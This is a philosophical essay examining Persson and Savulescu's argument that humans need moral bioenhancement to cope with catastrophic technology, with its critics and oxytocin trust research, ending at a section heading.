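# Ingmar Persson on Moral Enhancement as a Response to Catastrophic Technology

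## Who is Ingmar Persson, and why does he think human morality cannot cope with modern technology?

Ingmar Persson is a Swedish moral philosopher. Since 2008, he and Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who directed the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics for years, have argued that humans now have technology they are not morally equipped to handle. They want scientists to look for biomedical ways of making people morally better, to use alongside education, law and other traditional methods.

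Persson took his doctorate in 1981, taught at Lund and moved to the chair of practical philosophy at Gothenburg in 2004, according to an author note carried by the bookseller BiggerBooks. He is now emeritus there, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics lists him as a Distinguished Research Fellow. Most of his books are on other subjects. *The Retreat of Reason* (2005) is about what attitudes it is rational to take to time, personal identity and free will, and *From Morality to the End of Reason* (2013), *Inclusive Ethics* (2017) and *Morality from Compassion* (2021) are works of ethical theory. On his University of Gothenburg page, Persson describes his work with Savulescu as one of two main projects. The other is to revise common-sense morality in a consequentialist direction, that is, towards judging acts by their results. He has continued to write on the theme of the joint work,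 including a 2023 chapter, "Denialism Regarding Moral Mega-Problems", in *Value, Morality & Social Reality*, a volume in honour of three Lund philosophers.

It is mostly impossible to tell how Persson and Savulescu divided their work, though a contributor note covers one short piece, their *Reply to commentators on Unfit for the Future*. According to the note, the two met to discuss the responses, Persson wrote the draft, and Savulescu commented and redrafted. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) is only 143 pages long, and most of it is about the diagnosis. In his 2012 *Book review*, Sotala counted a single chapter on enhancement itself and thought the best part was the explanation of why nations fail to cooperate.

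### The terms

Moral enhancement is anything that makes people more likely to do what is morally right, which can include a parent's scolding. Moral bioenhancement does this by biomedical means, such as drugs or genetic intervention. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, reasoning or other mental abilities, and can also use drugs or genetic intervention. Ultimate Harm is Persson and Savulescu's name for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

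In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) aim to strengthen people's motivation to do what they *think* is just and beneficial, so they don't have to choose between rival moral theories. However, someone with bad moral beliefs might do more damage with a stronger will to act on them. Persson and Savulescu reply that people agree about justice and benefit widely enough for societies to have run on that agreement throughout history, and that rational reflection will have to settle the remaining disagreements.

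### A moral psychology for small groups

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human moral psychology is still adapted to the conditions in which humans lived for nearly all of their past. Societies were small enough for everybody to know everybody, and tools affected only the immediate surroundings and the immediate future. In the middle of the twentieth century, however, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect a similar power to reach far more people in this century, perhaps millions, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

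The argument depends on which traits people inherited. The first is limited altruism, which is strongest toward children and siblings, weaker toward friends and partners in cooperation, and very weak toward strangers. This made sense in a small society because help went to relatives and to people likely to return it, and groups whose members helped one another did better against rival groups. A sense of tit-for-tat discouraged people from taking help without returning it, since people felt gratitude to those who returned favours and anger at those who did not. Neither feeling is easily aroused by a person in need who lives on another continent or will be born in 2150, because that person has done nobody here a favour and never will.

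People are also biased towards the near future. They care more about events next week than events in thirty years, even when they know that the delay doesn't make the events any better or worse. The bias affects purely selfish choices too, as with smokers who cannot quit. Persson and Savulescu think it survived because the most urgent threats to our ancestors were generally the imminent ones. But carbon dioxide can build up in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, and its worst effects may take centuries to arrive.

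Sympathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. One suffering person in plain view can move an onlooker as much as a crowd does, and a crowd known only from a report moves him less than either. The authors don't explain how this helped anyone. They may not need to, because people in a band where everybody knew everybody had no distant millions to feel for.

Finally, people feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. Philosophers call the corresponding principle the act-omission doctrine. It suits a world in which people harm each other directly and everyone can see who did it. Persson and Savulescu add that harming is generally easier than helping, so every society needs strong rules against killing its own members but can manage with weaker rules about aid. In a rich country today, the same feeling lets people regard the poverty of foreigners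 as a misfortune they did not cause. A sense of ownership reinforces it, because people feel that what they made or claimed first is theirs, however badly someone else needs it. Persson and Savulescu think this helps explain why people tolerate a world in which, by the figure they cite, the 80 richest individuals own as much as the poorest half of humanity.

Not everyone will agree that all of these are defects. Hardly anybody would defend caring less about a harm merely because it comes later, but philosophers such as Samuel Scheffler hold that morality permits partiality to one's own children. Persson and Savulescu reject the act-omission doctrine but admit that it is controversial, and they treat which inherited attitudes are justified as a separate question. Their diagnosis rests partly on psychology and partly on their own ethical views, so a reader who thinks that people owe strangers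 little beyond not hurting them will find less wrong with human nature than Persson and Savulescu do.

### Why one driver does not stop driving

In his own work, Persson applies these ideas most fully to climate change. In *Climate Change* (2017), he calls it the hardest moral problem humanity faces because it is difficult to get enough people to cut emissions a great deal, even though they can reasonably agree that they ought to.

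Persson compares punching someone in the face with causing emissions by driving or flying. A punch is thrown by one person and immediately hurts one identifiable victim. How it causes harm is easy to understand, and most people do not do such things every day. Emissions cause harm later, to people nobody can identify. Countless people cause this harm together, and it is spread thinly over countless victims. Understanding how it happens takes science, and people have been driving for years without thinking it wrong. Persson argues that none of these differences makes the harm smaller. When the mechanism was obscure, people could justifiably doubt that there was any harm. The science has since removed that excuse, but people still do not *feel* that they are doing wrong.

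Persson borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how spreading a harm hides it. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. In one version, each torturer picks a single victim and raises a painful stimulus by a thousand units. In the other, each torturer raises the stimulus by one unit for every victim, a change too small for anyone to notice. Each victim ends up with a thousand units in both versions, but in the second every torturer can tell himself that he made no perceptible difference to anybody. Drivers are in the same position, because no single car measurably alters the temperature, but the world's cars, which Persson puts at 700 to 800 million, do great harm together.

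In the tragedy of the commons, a standard cooperation problem, herdsmen overgraze a shared pasture because each has a motive to cheat. In an invented example with ten herdsmen, each one who keeps a cow off the grass loses 1 unit of benefit and provides 3 to the village, shared equally. If all ten do it, each loses 1 and receives 3. But whatever the others do, a herdsman who holds back loses 1 and gets back only 0.3 from his own restraint, so he is 0.7 better off if he cheats. A village can deal with this because the herdsmen know each other and can see whose cows are out, and any penalty above 0.7 leaves a cheat worse off.

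If we apply the same figures to 750 million drivers instead of ten herdsmen, a driver who gives up his car loses 1 and gets back 3 divided by 750 million, which is four billionths. If nine tenths of the benefit goes to non-drivers abroad and people not yet born, each driver gets back only 0.3 for the 1 he loses, even if every driver on Earth stops. Unlike the herdsmen, these drivers have no selfish reason to want an agreement that binds them all.

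That leaves concern for others, and in theory the driver would not need much of it. If damage rises in proportion to emissions, he still gives up only 1 unit of welfare to do others 3 units of good. He would stop if he added up the effects on strangers and gave their welfare just over a third of the weight he gives his own. But according to Persson, human sympathy responds to the effect on each victim rather than the total, and one driver does almost no harm to any single victim.

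Real climate negotiations are harder than the herdsmen's. The herdsmen are roughly equal, so they can split the cuts equally. In Persson's comparison, China had about four times the population of the United States, while Americans emitted almost three times as much per head and had put roughly three times as much carbon dioxide into the air since 1850. The two countries can argue indefinitely about what a fair share is. Some cold countries may even gain from warming. Nobody can reliably police a treaty over decades, and later generations, who never signed it, will have to keep making sacrifices for the people who come after them. Because each generation has reason to fear that the next will give up, it has an incentive to give up first.

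### Why voters will not fix it

Persson and Savulescu doubt that democratic governments will use taxes or bans to cut the emissions that individual drivers won't cut voluntarily. The traits that make people reluctant to cut their own emissions also make them reluctant to vote for a party that would cut them. Persson expects parties that promise jobs, schools, health care or tighter immigration to win elections, since these issues affect the people who are voting. A politician who neglects the climate runs little risk, because a disaster that can definitely be traced to emissions is unlikely to happen during his time in office, or even his lifetime. A terrorist attack, however, could come next month and end his career. Voters accept costly measures against terrorists much more readily than limits on their own driving, because the harm is obvious and they are not the culprits. Oil companies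 also have the money to play up any remaining doubts about the harm emissions cause.

Persson and Savulescu apply the same analysis to global poverty. They observe that only a few rich countries have met the United Nations' long-standing target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

The record fits their explanation, but it also fits others. Governments can fail to act because voters care too little about foreigners and future people, but also because voters have false beliefs or international institutions are weak. The six features that hide climate harm would mislead a dictator as easily as they mislead voters. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that elections will produce the needed sacrifices, but no reason to expect better from another system.

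### Buchanan and Powell's challenge

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have made the most serious attack on the diagnosis, first in an article and then at length in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They accept that morality evolved in small groups competing with other groups, but reject Persson and Savulescu's inference that it is therefore rigid. They argue that an evolved adaptation need not be rigid, and neither need a trait that everyone has, because everyone may have grown up in conditions that bring it out. To know how far a trait can change, we have to know how it develops now, and an account of its origin is at best indirect evidence of that.

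Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders develops much like the protective armour of some water fleas, which grows only if they detect chemical traces of a predator. The hostility develops where people meet signs of the dangers that other groups once posed, such as infectious disease, scarcity and physical insecurity, or propaganda that imitates these signs. When those signs are removed, moral concern can widen without any change in human biology. They think this has happened on a large scale over roughly the last 250 years, as states suppressed private violence, courts settled disputes, markets rewarded dealings with strangers and governments recognised human rights. Their best example is Britain's abolition of the slave trade and then of slavery in the Empire, which was expensive for Britain.

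They dispute the facts about what motivates people on climate change. Few people now deny having obligations to future generations, they say, and much of the American opposition to climate policy comes from the false belief that the evidence is weak or that climate change is a hoax. No drug will correct that belief, but better institutions for spreading knowledge might, and institutions have solved collective action problems many times before.

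Persson and Savulescu's first answer, in the 2017 paper, is that the water flea analogy covers only a fragment of human moral psychology. People neglect future generations who pose no threat to them, and favour their own children without fearing other people's. Nepotism thrives even in palaces, where goods are plentiful, because the highest status and the greatest power are still scarce. Persson and Savulescu also distrust the evidence of moral progress. They say that official morality has improved but motivation lags well behind it. For example, a European Union treaty requires member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals, yet farmers in the Union breed and kill animals for food by the billion.

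Buchanan and Powell's book answers these objections, which they had already heard from the two men. They argue that abolition was more than a declaration because people made sacrifices for it. They accept that favouritism towards family and the bias towards the near future are not reactions to outsiders, but argue that the secure conditions that calm hostility also let people criticise their own norms and make rules to counter their weaknesses. Governments and companies now have procedures against nepotism, and liability law makes firms consider consequences years away. This seems right, and it shows that people can restrain a bias without losing it. It is less clear whether the argument extends to the hardest case, climate policy. The people freed by abolition were alive, and campaigners could describe what was being done to them, whereas most of the people who would benefit from climate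 policy do not exist yet.

Persson and Savulescu's second, deeper answer, in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), is that an end to hostility is not yet moral concern. A group that no longer fears its neighbours may start trading with them but still regard them only as useful. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that dealings with outsiders historically rested on self-interest, and that altruism is tightly bound to partiality. If so, their theory explains peaceful commerce but not concern for outsiders for their own sake. Laws and penalties do not supply this concern, because the threat of punishment works on selfish motives and people have to vote for the laws first.

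In making this point, though, the two men change their position. In 2017 they charged Buchanan and Powell with underestimating how much of human morality is hard-wired, and called the graded pattern of concern largely insensitive to rational persuasion. In 2019 they say that altruism is more open to reasoning than their critics allow, because people can choose to imagine a stranger's pain vividly, which tends to arouse sympathy. The two statements can be reconciled if nobody will ever love strangers as they love their children, and if reflection can still extend people's concern well beyond their families. But the further reflection can extend it, the less obvious it is that biological enhancement is also needed.

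Buchanan and Powell also disagree with Persson and Savulescu about history, though less than it first appears. Buchanan and Powell see monumental moral progress in recent centuries. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied moral progress, and claim only that it has fallen far behind technological progress. Their evidence is that Buddha and Socrates still have things to teach about morality, while the physics of the same period is hopelessly out of date. That is a weak test, because ethics may not accumulate as physics does, and old books are poor evidence of how people behave. On behaviour, their 2011 paper quotes a figure from the psychologist Steven Pinker that helps the other side. Had the wars of the twentieth century killed at the rate of a typical tribal society, they would have left two billion dead instead of 100 million. Persson and Savulescu respond that a single outbreak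 of violence could now end all life on Earth. This argument is stronger, and it requires only that human beings have improved more slowly than their weapons.

Both sides end up accepting that biomedical means may have some place and that institutions matter. Persson and Savulescu call their proposal "cautious" and do not rank biology above culture. But they think biomedical enhancement will probably prove indispensable, while Buchanan and Powell think it is unlikely to be necessary or even to play a major part. Buchanan and Powell also find the proposal inconsistent, because treating enough people fast enough would take enormous political will and international agreement, and a culture capable of that would hardly be too weak to solve the original problems.

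The 2019 reply is that people can be too weak to act well in the moment and still strong enough to prepare. Someone who knows when calm that he ought to drive less, but foresees that he will drive anyway when it rains, might accept a treatment now that would strengthen his resolve later. That works for a person who already wants to change, but Persson and Savulescu admit that a whole society faces a bootstrapping problem they do not know how to solve. The people who must decide to fund the research, and then use its results properly on themselves, are the same morally imperfect people who need it. They add that moral education has always faced the same difficulty.

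## Do weapons of mass destruction make moral enhancement urgent?

Climate change is the work of billions of people, most of whom mean no harm. When Persson and Savulescu first argued for moral enhancement, in a 2008 paper, they were mainly worried about a few very bad people getting hold of very powerful weapons. They set out the argument in five steps:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
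2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do such a thing, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to include some of them, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
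5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

The British philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects step 1, accepts step 4 and thinks step 5 does not follow.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu's original example was the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which a gunman killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time. Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Anyone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes little longer than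 shooting them would, and although the vaccine took a long time to develop, so did the semi-automatic handgun.

In their 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu say they never denied that such rescues happen. They claim that people have fewer chances to save several lives than to take them. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today by driving into them. To save as many, the driver would have to come across people in danger and be able to rescue them, and most people are never in that position.

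They raise a harder case themselves. They cite a figure that most people in rich countries could save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to effective charities. They answer that this is possible only because the world is so unequal and because other people built the charities, so the donor cannot take all the credit. For a fair comparison, they say, we should imagine "harm" agencies that killed people just as cheaply. But the question was how easy it is to save lives, which is separate from who gets the credit, and the driver also relied on other people to build his car.

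Harris's best example is smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century and now kills nobody. Eradication is permanent, so it keeps saving lives every year. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization's final campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, however badly run, while a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many people much faster. Spreading the disease, as English colonists did with infected blankets, also takes less knowledge than protecting people from it, which required medical research. They add that a world safe from smallpox is still vulnerable to other diseases, such as Ebola, which had no practical vaccine at the time. Regulators licensed one in 2019, which supports Harris, though an attacker needs only one disease that has no vaccine.

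Persson and Savulescu also argue that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good. A person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them destroys all the good in her future. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. A rescuer who pulls her out of a river supplies only one of the conditions her life depends on, so he cannot take credit for her whole future.

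This conflicts with the same paper's definition of benefiting someone as making her better off than she would have been without the act, and of harming her as making her worse off. Suppose a woman has forty good years ahead of her. A murderer would take those years from her, and a stranger who saved her from drowning would give her the same forty years, so by this definition the harm and the benefit are equal. The house of cards helps explain why chances to kill are more common than chances to save, but it doesn't make a death count for more than a rescue.

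The rest of the argument does not need a general law about harm and benefit, only that an attacker with a sufficiently powerful weapon has to succeed just once. Harris objects that if a madman can destroy the world in an instant, a good person can save it just as fast by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that this saves the world only until the next madman or asteroid. No one can guarantee that worthwhile life will go on forever, even though someone might bring about Ultimate Harm.

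### How few attackers would it take?

Step 2 is a prediction about access. In 2011, Persson and Savulescu wrote that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth. They listed artificial intelligence among the means but did not explain how it would cause destruction.

Recent evidence about AI is mostly about whether it helps people use the other weapons on their list, and it partly supports them. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model would do so. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert assessment backed by some thirty governments, noted that several developers had taken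 similar precautions in 2025, but that it was still hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hold attackers back. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, a few of which the group broke into. This evidence suggests that AI is lowering the skill an attacker needs, but it falls far short of showing that millions of people could end life on Earth.

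Step 3 is about how many of the people with the means to cause a catastrophe would use them. Persson and Savulescu give no numbers, but an invented example shows how the step works. Suppose a million people have the means, each decides independently, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of going ahead. The expected number of attackers is ten. The chance that there are none is 0.99999 to the power of one million, which is less than one in 10,000.

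| Share of people who would attack | Expected attackers in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | above 99.99% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | above 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | about 1% |

A treatment that halved the number of people willing to commit mass murder would be a remarkable success, but it would barely reduce the risk in this example. To bring the risk down to 1%, the treatment would have to make such people a thousand times rarer. It would also have to reach the would-be attackers. If 90% of the population took it and the would-be attackers were all in the other 10%, the risk would not fall.

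These figures assume that every attacker succeeds. If each has only a 1% chance of success, ten expected attackers produce about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe and five produce about 4.9%, so halving their number nearly halves the risk. Partial enhancement is therefore valuable while the weapons are unreliable, but much less so once they work reliably.

Harris saw part of this problem. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that eliminating the risk would take a moral enhancement that "extends to all of us", but they said only that it could *reduce* malevolence. A reduction is not enough if even one remaining attacker is too many. Harris adds that malice isn't the only danger, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one could be too many. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) uses the phrase "error or terror" for the two ways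 a person might turn a powerful technology into a catastrophe.

Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence may be just as dangerous as wickedness. They say they focused on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement, and that they claimed only that enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not that it was sufficient.

That is a fair answer to Harris, but it is not clear that Persson and Savulescu have shown even that moral enhancement is necessary. The expected number of attackers is the number of people with the means to attack multiplied by the share who are willing. Cutting the number with the means from a million to a thousand therefore reduces expected attackers as much as cutting the willing share by a factor of a thousand. Persson and Savulescu do not mention restricting access in step 3. The only alternatives they mention there are a drastic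 cut in the human population and mass genetic screening, and they reject both as morally unacceptable.

Yet Persson and Savulescu pointed out in 2011 that pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands, and that societies use laws and security measures to stop them from abusing this power. These measures can fail, as they did in 2015 when a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner and killed 150 people, including himself. The world can survive failures of that size, but not one failure with a weapon that ends all life. Persson and Savulescu also think the growth in destructive power almost certainly can't be reversed. That is plausible for published knowledge but less so for plutonium, which governments can guard.

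### Should science wait?

Harris took step 5 to mean that scientific progress is bad overall and that cognitive enhancement should wait until moral enhancement is perfect. He wrote that people would meanwhile keep dying of things that faster science might have prevented. Faster science might also produce antidotes to engineered diseases, or ways to divert asteroids.

Persson and Savulescu reply that they wrote "in one respect" and expressly left the overall balance open. Harris had already called that disclaimer "disingenuous", with some reason. In the same 2008 paper, they described the added danger from cognitive enhancement as an "unacceptable increase" in the risk of death and disaster, which sounds like a judgment about the overall balance.

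By 2011 they had nevertheless gone further, speculating that technological development became bad all things considered about half a century earlier, when it first supplied the means of Ultimate Harm, and that it would stay bad as long as people could not handle those means responsibly. In their 2012 summary of *Unfit for the Future* they were more cautious, writing that progress since the atomic bomb was "no longer clearly to the overall advantage of humanity". They have never concluded that research should stop, because they expect it to provide the remedy.

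Elizabeth Fenton sees a dilemma here in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Biological moral enhancement would require major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would probably help produce. Speeding up science may help the people who want to destroy us, but slowing it down means losing the moral enhancement that was supposed to stop them.

Persson and Savulescu give the best answer in their reply to Harris, where they say it would hardly be coherent to hold back research they might need to find moral enhancement in time. "Why can't we have both?" they ask. They want scientists to go ahead with cognitive enhancement and direct some of the faster research towards moral bioenhancement. This is consistent, but it leaves a race between cognitive and moral enhancement, because faster science also helps people who design weapons, and they have a head start. Moral enhancement also has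 to reach almost everybody, since one malicious person with a weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose a way to develop moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement becomes widespread. They would first offer cognitive enhancement, under regulation, only to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, members of the public could have cognitive enhancement too, provided they accepted the moral enhancement first. Keeping the first group small reduces the risk. At the invented rate of one attacker per 100,000 people, a group of 10,000 researchers would have about a 10% chance of including an attacker, compared with near certainty for a million people. But research on how to change human motivation could also be useful to someone who wants obedient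 soldiers, and regulating who receives cognitive enhancement would not keep the findings from him.

Fenton also criticizes how Persson and Savulescu weigh risks against benefits. In 2008 they compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount, which they said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They thought the prize was small because "our" quality of life is already high. Fenton replies that this is true only of the lucky, and that people living with disease, disability or failing crops could gain a great deal. Fenton adds that staying out of the lottery isn't safe either, because enhanced scientists might find a way to reverse the effects of carbon emissions that ordinary scientists would miss.

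Persson and Savulescu responded that their argument rests on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. This answers the objection about the size of the potential gains, since a large gain may still not be worth a small risk of losing everything. But in the climate example, slow scientific progress also carries a risk of catastrophe, which would have to be given the same special weight.

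### Cleverness and goodness

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that people can become cleverer without becoming better, and the other way round. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon deny that these two aims can be separated. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make everyday decisions, and Matilda, who is well informed about science but follows a columnist's advice on how to live without asking why it is good advice. Both lack some kind of wisdom, which is a moral good as well as an intellectual one. You can't live well without knowing how, and most writers on the subject hold that a wise person cannot be wicked.

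Persson and Savulescu think that a sense of justice consists largely of emotions such as gratitude and anger. But they argue that being angry with someone involves thinking that he has done wrong, so anyone who wants to improve people's anger has to improve their judgement too.

The point about emotions is convincing, because stronger indignation does no good if it is directed at the wrong person. The point about wisdom is weaker. A drug that sharpened a chemist's memory and concentration would help him make a nerve agent whether or not he was wise, and refusing to call it real cognitive enhancement would not make it safer. Carter and Gordon also admit in a footnote that Dennis Whitcomb, the philosopher they cite on wisdom and wickedness, does not accept that the two are incompatible. Persson and Savulescu had already told Harris that cognitive enhancement is no obvious help to someone who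 knows what he ought to do and still doesn't do it.

Carter and Gordon end by recommending that we drop the two labels and ask whether each proposed enhancement would lead people to treat each other better, and whether it would make anyone more likely to create or use destructive technology. Persson and Savulescu could adopt these questions without giving up anything important.

*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (Torres, 2017) argues that moral enhancement could reduce the threat from some malicious agents but make others considerably more dangerous. More sympathy would make a robber who doesn't care about his victims less dangerous. But someone who believes that life contains so much suffering that it would be kinder to end it all already thinks he would be acting for the good of others. More altruism and willpower might lead him to go through with it. Persson and Savulescu's appeal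 to broad agreement about justice and benefit is reassuring about the average person, but it doesn't address this threat, because a single attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### From terrorists to ordinary people

Persson and Savulescu have since shifted their focus from the malicious minority. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill thinks a wonderful future is much more likely than a terrible one, partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even atrocities, he argues, are usually a means to something else, such as power.

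Persson and Savulescu accept the claim about motives but reject the conclusion. People who care most about themselves and their families will often harm strangers, either as a means to a smaller benefit or as a side effect of getting it. They will also do harm by mistake. A working body or ecosystem depends on many parts functioning together, so there are many more ways to damage it by accident than to improve it. A government could start a nuclear war to gain power, or by mistake, without wanting anybody to suffer. Persson and Savulescu add that the worst pain is worse than the best pleasure is good, which MacAskill concedes.

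However, the ease of causing harm doesn't settle whether harm outweighs good, because self-interest also has good side effects. A baker who wants only to earn a living still feeds the neighborhood, and people repeat arrangements that work and abandon many that don't. This kind of correction requires people to survive their mistakes and have time to learn from them, so it helps least with the weapons that worry Persson and Savulescu most.

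MacAskill also suggests that a society's values can become fixed for a very long time, and the future would be safer if longtermist values did. Persson and Savulescu doubt that this will happen while people remain as partial as they are. MacAskill writes that he took a long time to come round to longtermism, and they don't expect people who are less well informed and less morally motivated to do better.

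The new version of the argument is less vulnerable to the objection that a single attacker whom moral enhancement failed to reach could still cause a catastrophe. If the danger comes from large numbers of ordinary people who put themselves and their families first, making many of them somewhat less partial could reduce it, even if the treatment never reached the worst of them. Persson and Savulescu still hold that moral enhancement is necessary, but they now say that people may also need cognitive enhancement to better predict the consequences of their actions. Harris had made a similar point to them in 2010.

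## Could drugs, genes or other means make people moral enough to reduce the danger?

The proposal assumes that someone can find a way to make people more moral. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, which they regard as the core of morality. They distinguish altruism from empathy, which they define as the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else. A con man may have plenty of empathy in this sense, but altruism also includes wanting the other person to feel good and not to suffer. A sense of justice keeps people's anger in proportion to the offence and directs it only at those who deserve it.

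### Why they look to biology

Persson and Savulescu argue that both dispositions have a biological basis, so biomedical treatment should in principle be able to change them. For the sense of justice, their 2008 paper relied on twins who played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Many people still reject low offers because they find them unfair. Identical twins behaved much more alike than fraternal twins did. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, but only identical twins share all their genes, so genes probably make a difference.

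Persson and Savulescu cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who argues that women generally have more empathy than men. By "empathy" he means roughly what Persson and Savulescu mean by altruism. They connect this difference with the fact that men commit more murders, and suggest using biomedical methods to make men in general more like women in empathy and aggression, or rather "more like the men who are more like women".

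The sex difference is weak evidence, because parents and schools treat girls and boys differently from the start. The twin results are better evidence, but they show only that genes influence how people respond to unfairness. Height is also strongly heritable, and no pill makes an adult taller, so a trait's heritability doesn't show that drugs can change it.

Persson and Savulescu look beyond education because they think the main problem is motivation. They agree with Harris that education and reasoning help against racism, but while he believes these can defeat it, they suspect that anti-racism often covers a hostility that returns when resources become scarce, as they think happened in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They argue that being good takes a motive strong enough to overpower selfishness, favouritism and dislike of outsiders, and that more teaching won't give this motive to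 someone who already knows what is right. Alexander Andersson, then a master's student at Persson's university, disagreed in the discussion under his blog post, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. He thought that a racist probably does what he believes is right, in which case he needs better beliefs more than willpower.

Hormonal castration is the nearest thing to moral bioenhancement in use today. Many states use it on sex offenders, as BMJ's *Making Humans Morally Better Won't Fix the Problems of Climate Change* (2016) points out, and Persson and Savulescu say that no form of cognitive enhancement is as effective with paedophiles. They regret that it also deprives the offender of any sexual enjoyment, and would prefer a treatment that redirected his desires towards adults. But either treatment would only weaken or redirect one dangerous desire,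 without making him care more about anybody.

Nothing comparable exists for ordinary indifference to strangers. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu admitted that techniques of moral bioenhancement "are not imminent", and that finding and applying them would take "quite possibly too much time". In their book, they concede that scientists have found no biomedical means with sufficiently precise effects and may never find any. They add that the field was tiny and only a few years old. In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), they call for biomedical means "should this turn out to be possible".

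### Oxytocin and trust

The book's candidates included oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, tested it on men playing a trust game, in which an investor decides how much of his money to give a stranger. The experimenters triple that amount, and the stranger decides how much, if any, to return. Of the 29 investors who inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who inhaled a placebo.

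Six studies by other laboratories had failed to repeat this result by 2015, according to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the original experiment, then joined Declerck, Boone and colleagues in a much larger replication, reported in *Oxytocin and Trust* (2020). The team registered its hypothesis before collecting any data, then tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. Half inhaled oxytocin and half salt water. Some of the men sat in private cubicles and never met, while others first sat at a table in groups of eight, much as in the original experiment.

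The team expected oxytocin to work best on the men who had met, but it did not increase their trust. Among those who had not met, it seemed to increase trust only in men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier. The researchers had not predicted this result and said it called for caution.

In August 2026 Fehr, Declerck and two colleagues published a direct test of the unexpected result. AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports that they recruited 359 men with a low disposition to trust and had them play anonymously. Those on oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than those on the placebo. When the team added comparable men from an earlier study, for a total of 578, the difference was almost 17%. However, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll and colleagues ran their own replication with 211 people and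 pooled the results with those of 321 people from Declerck's. They found no meaningful effect, and no sign that it depended on how trusting people were beforehand. The results may be compatible, because the 2026 team recruited only distrustful men and kept them strictly anonymous. At best, oxytocin makes distrustful men somewhat more trusting of strangers they never meet.

That is far from enough to prevent a catastrophe. Each investor in the 2026 experiment had 12 euros. If a man on the placebo entrusted 6 of them, a 15% increase would be 90 cents. Investors also stood to gain, since the stranger might return more than they had handed over. The driver in Persson's climate example has to make a sacrifice for people who will never repay him, and a trust game doesn't measure willingness to do that. Trust also isn't always a virtue, since the neighbours of a man who is building a bomb ought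 to trust him less.

Oxytocin may even make people more partial. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, a systematic review, describes a placebo-controlled trial in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and could lie about their success to benefit their group. The men given oxytocin lied more and faster. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour other Dutch people. Given what happened to the original trust result, these findings also need large replications. If they are confirmed, oxytocin strengthens the partiality that Persson and Savulescu want to overcome.

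### Serotonin and harm

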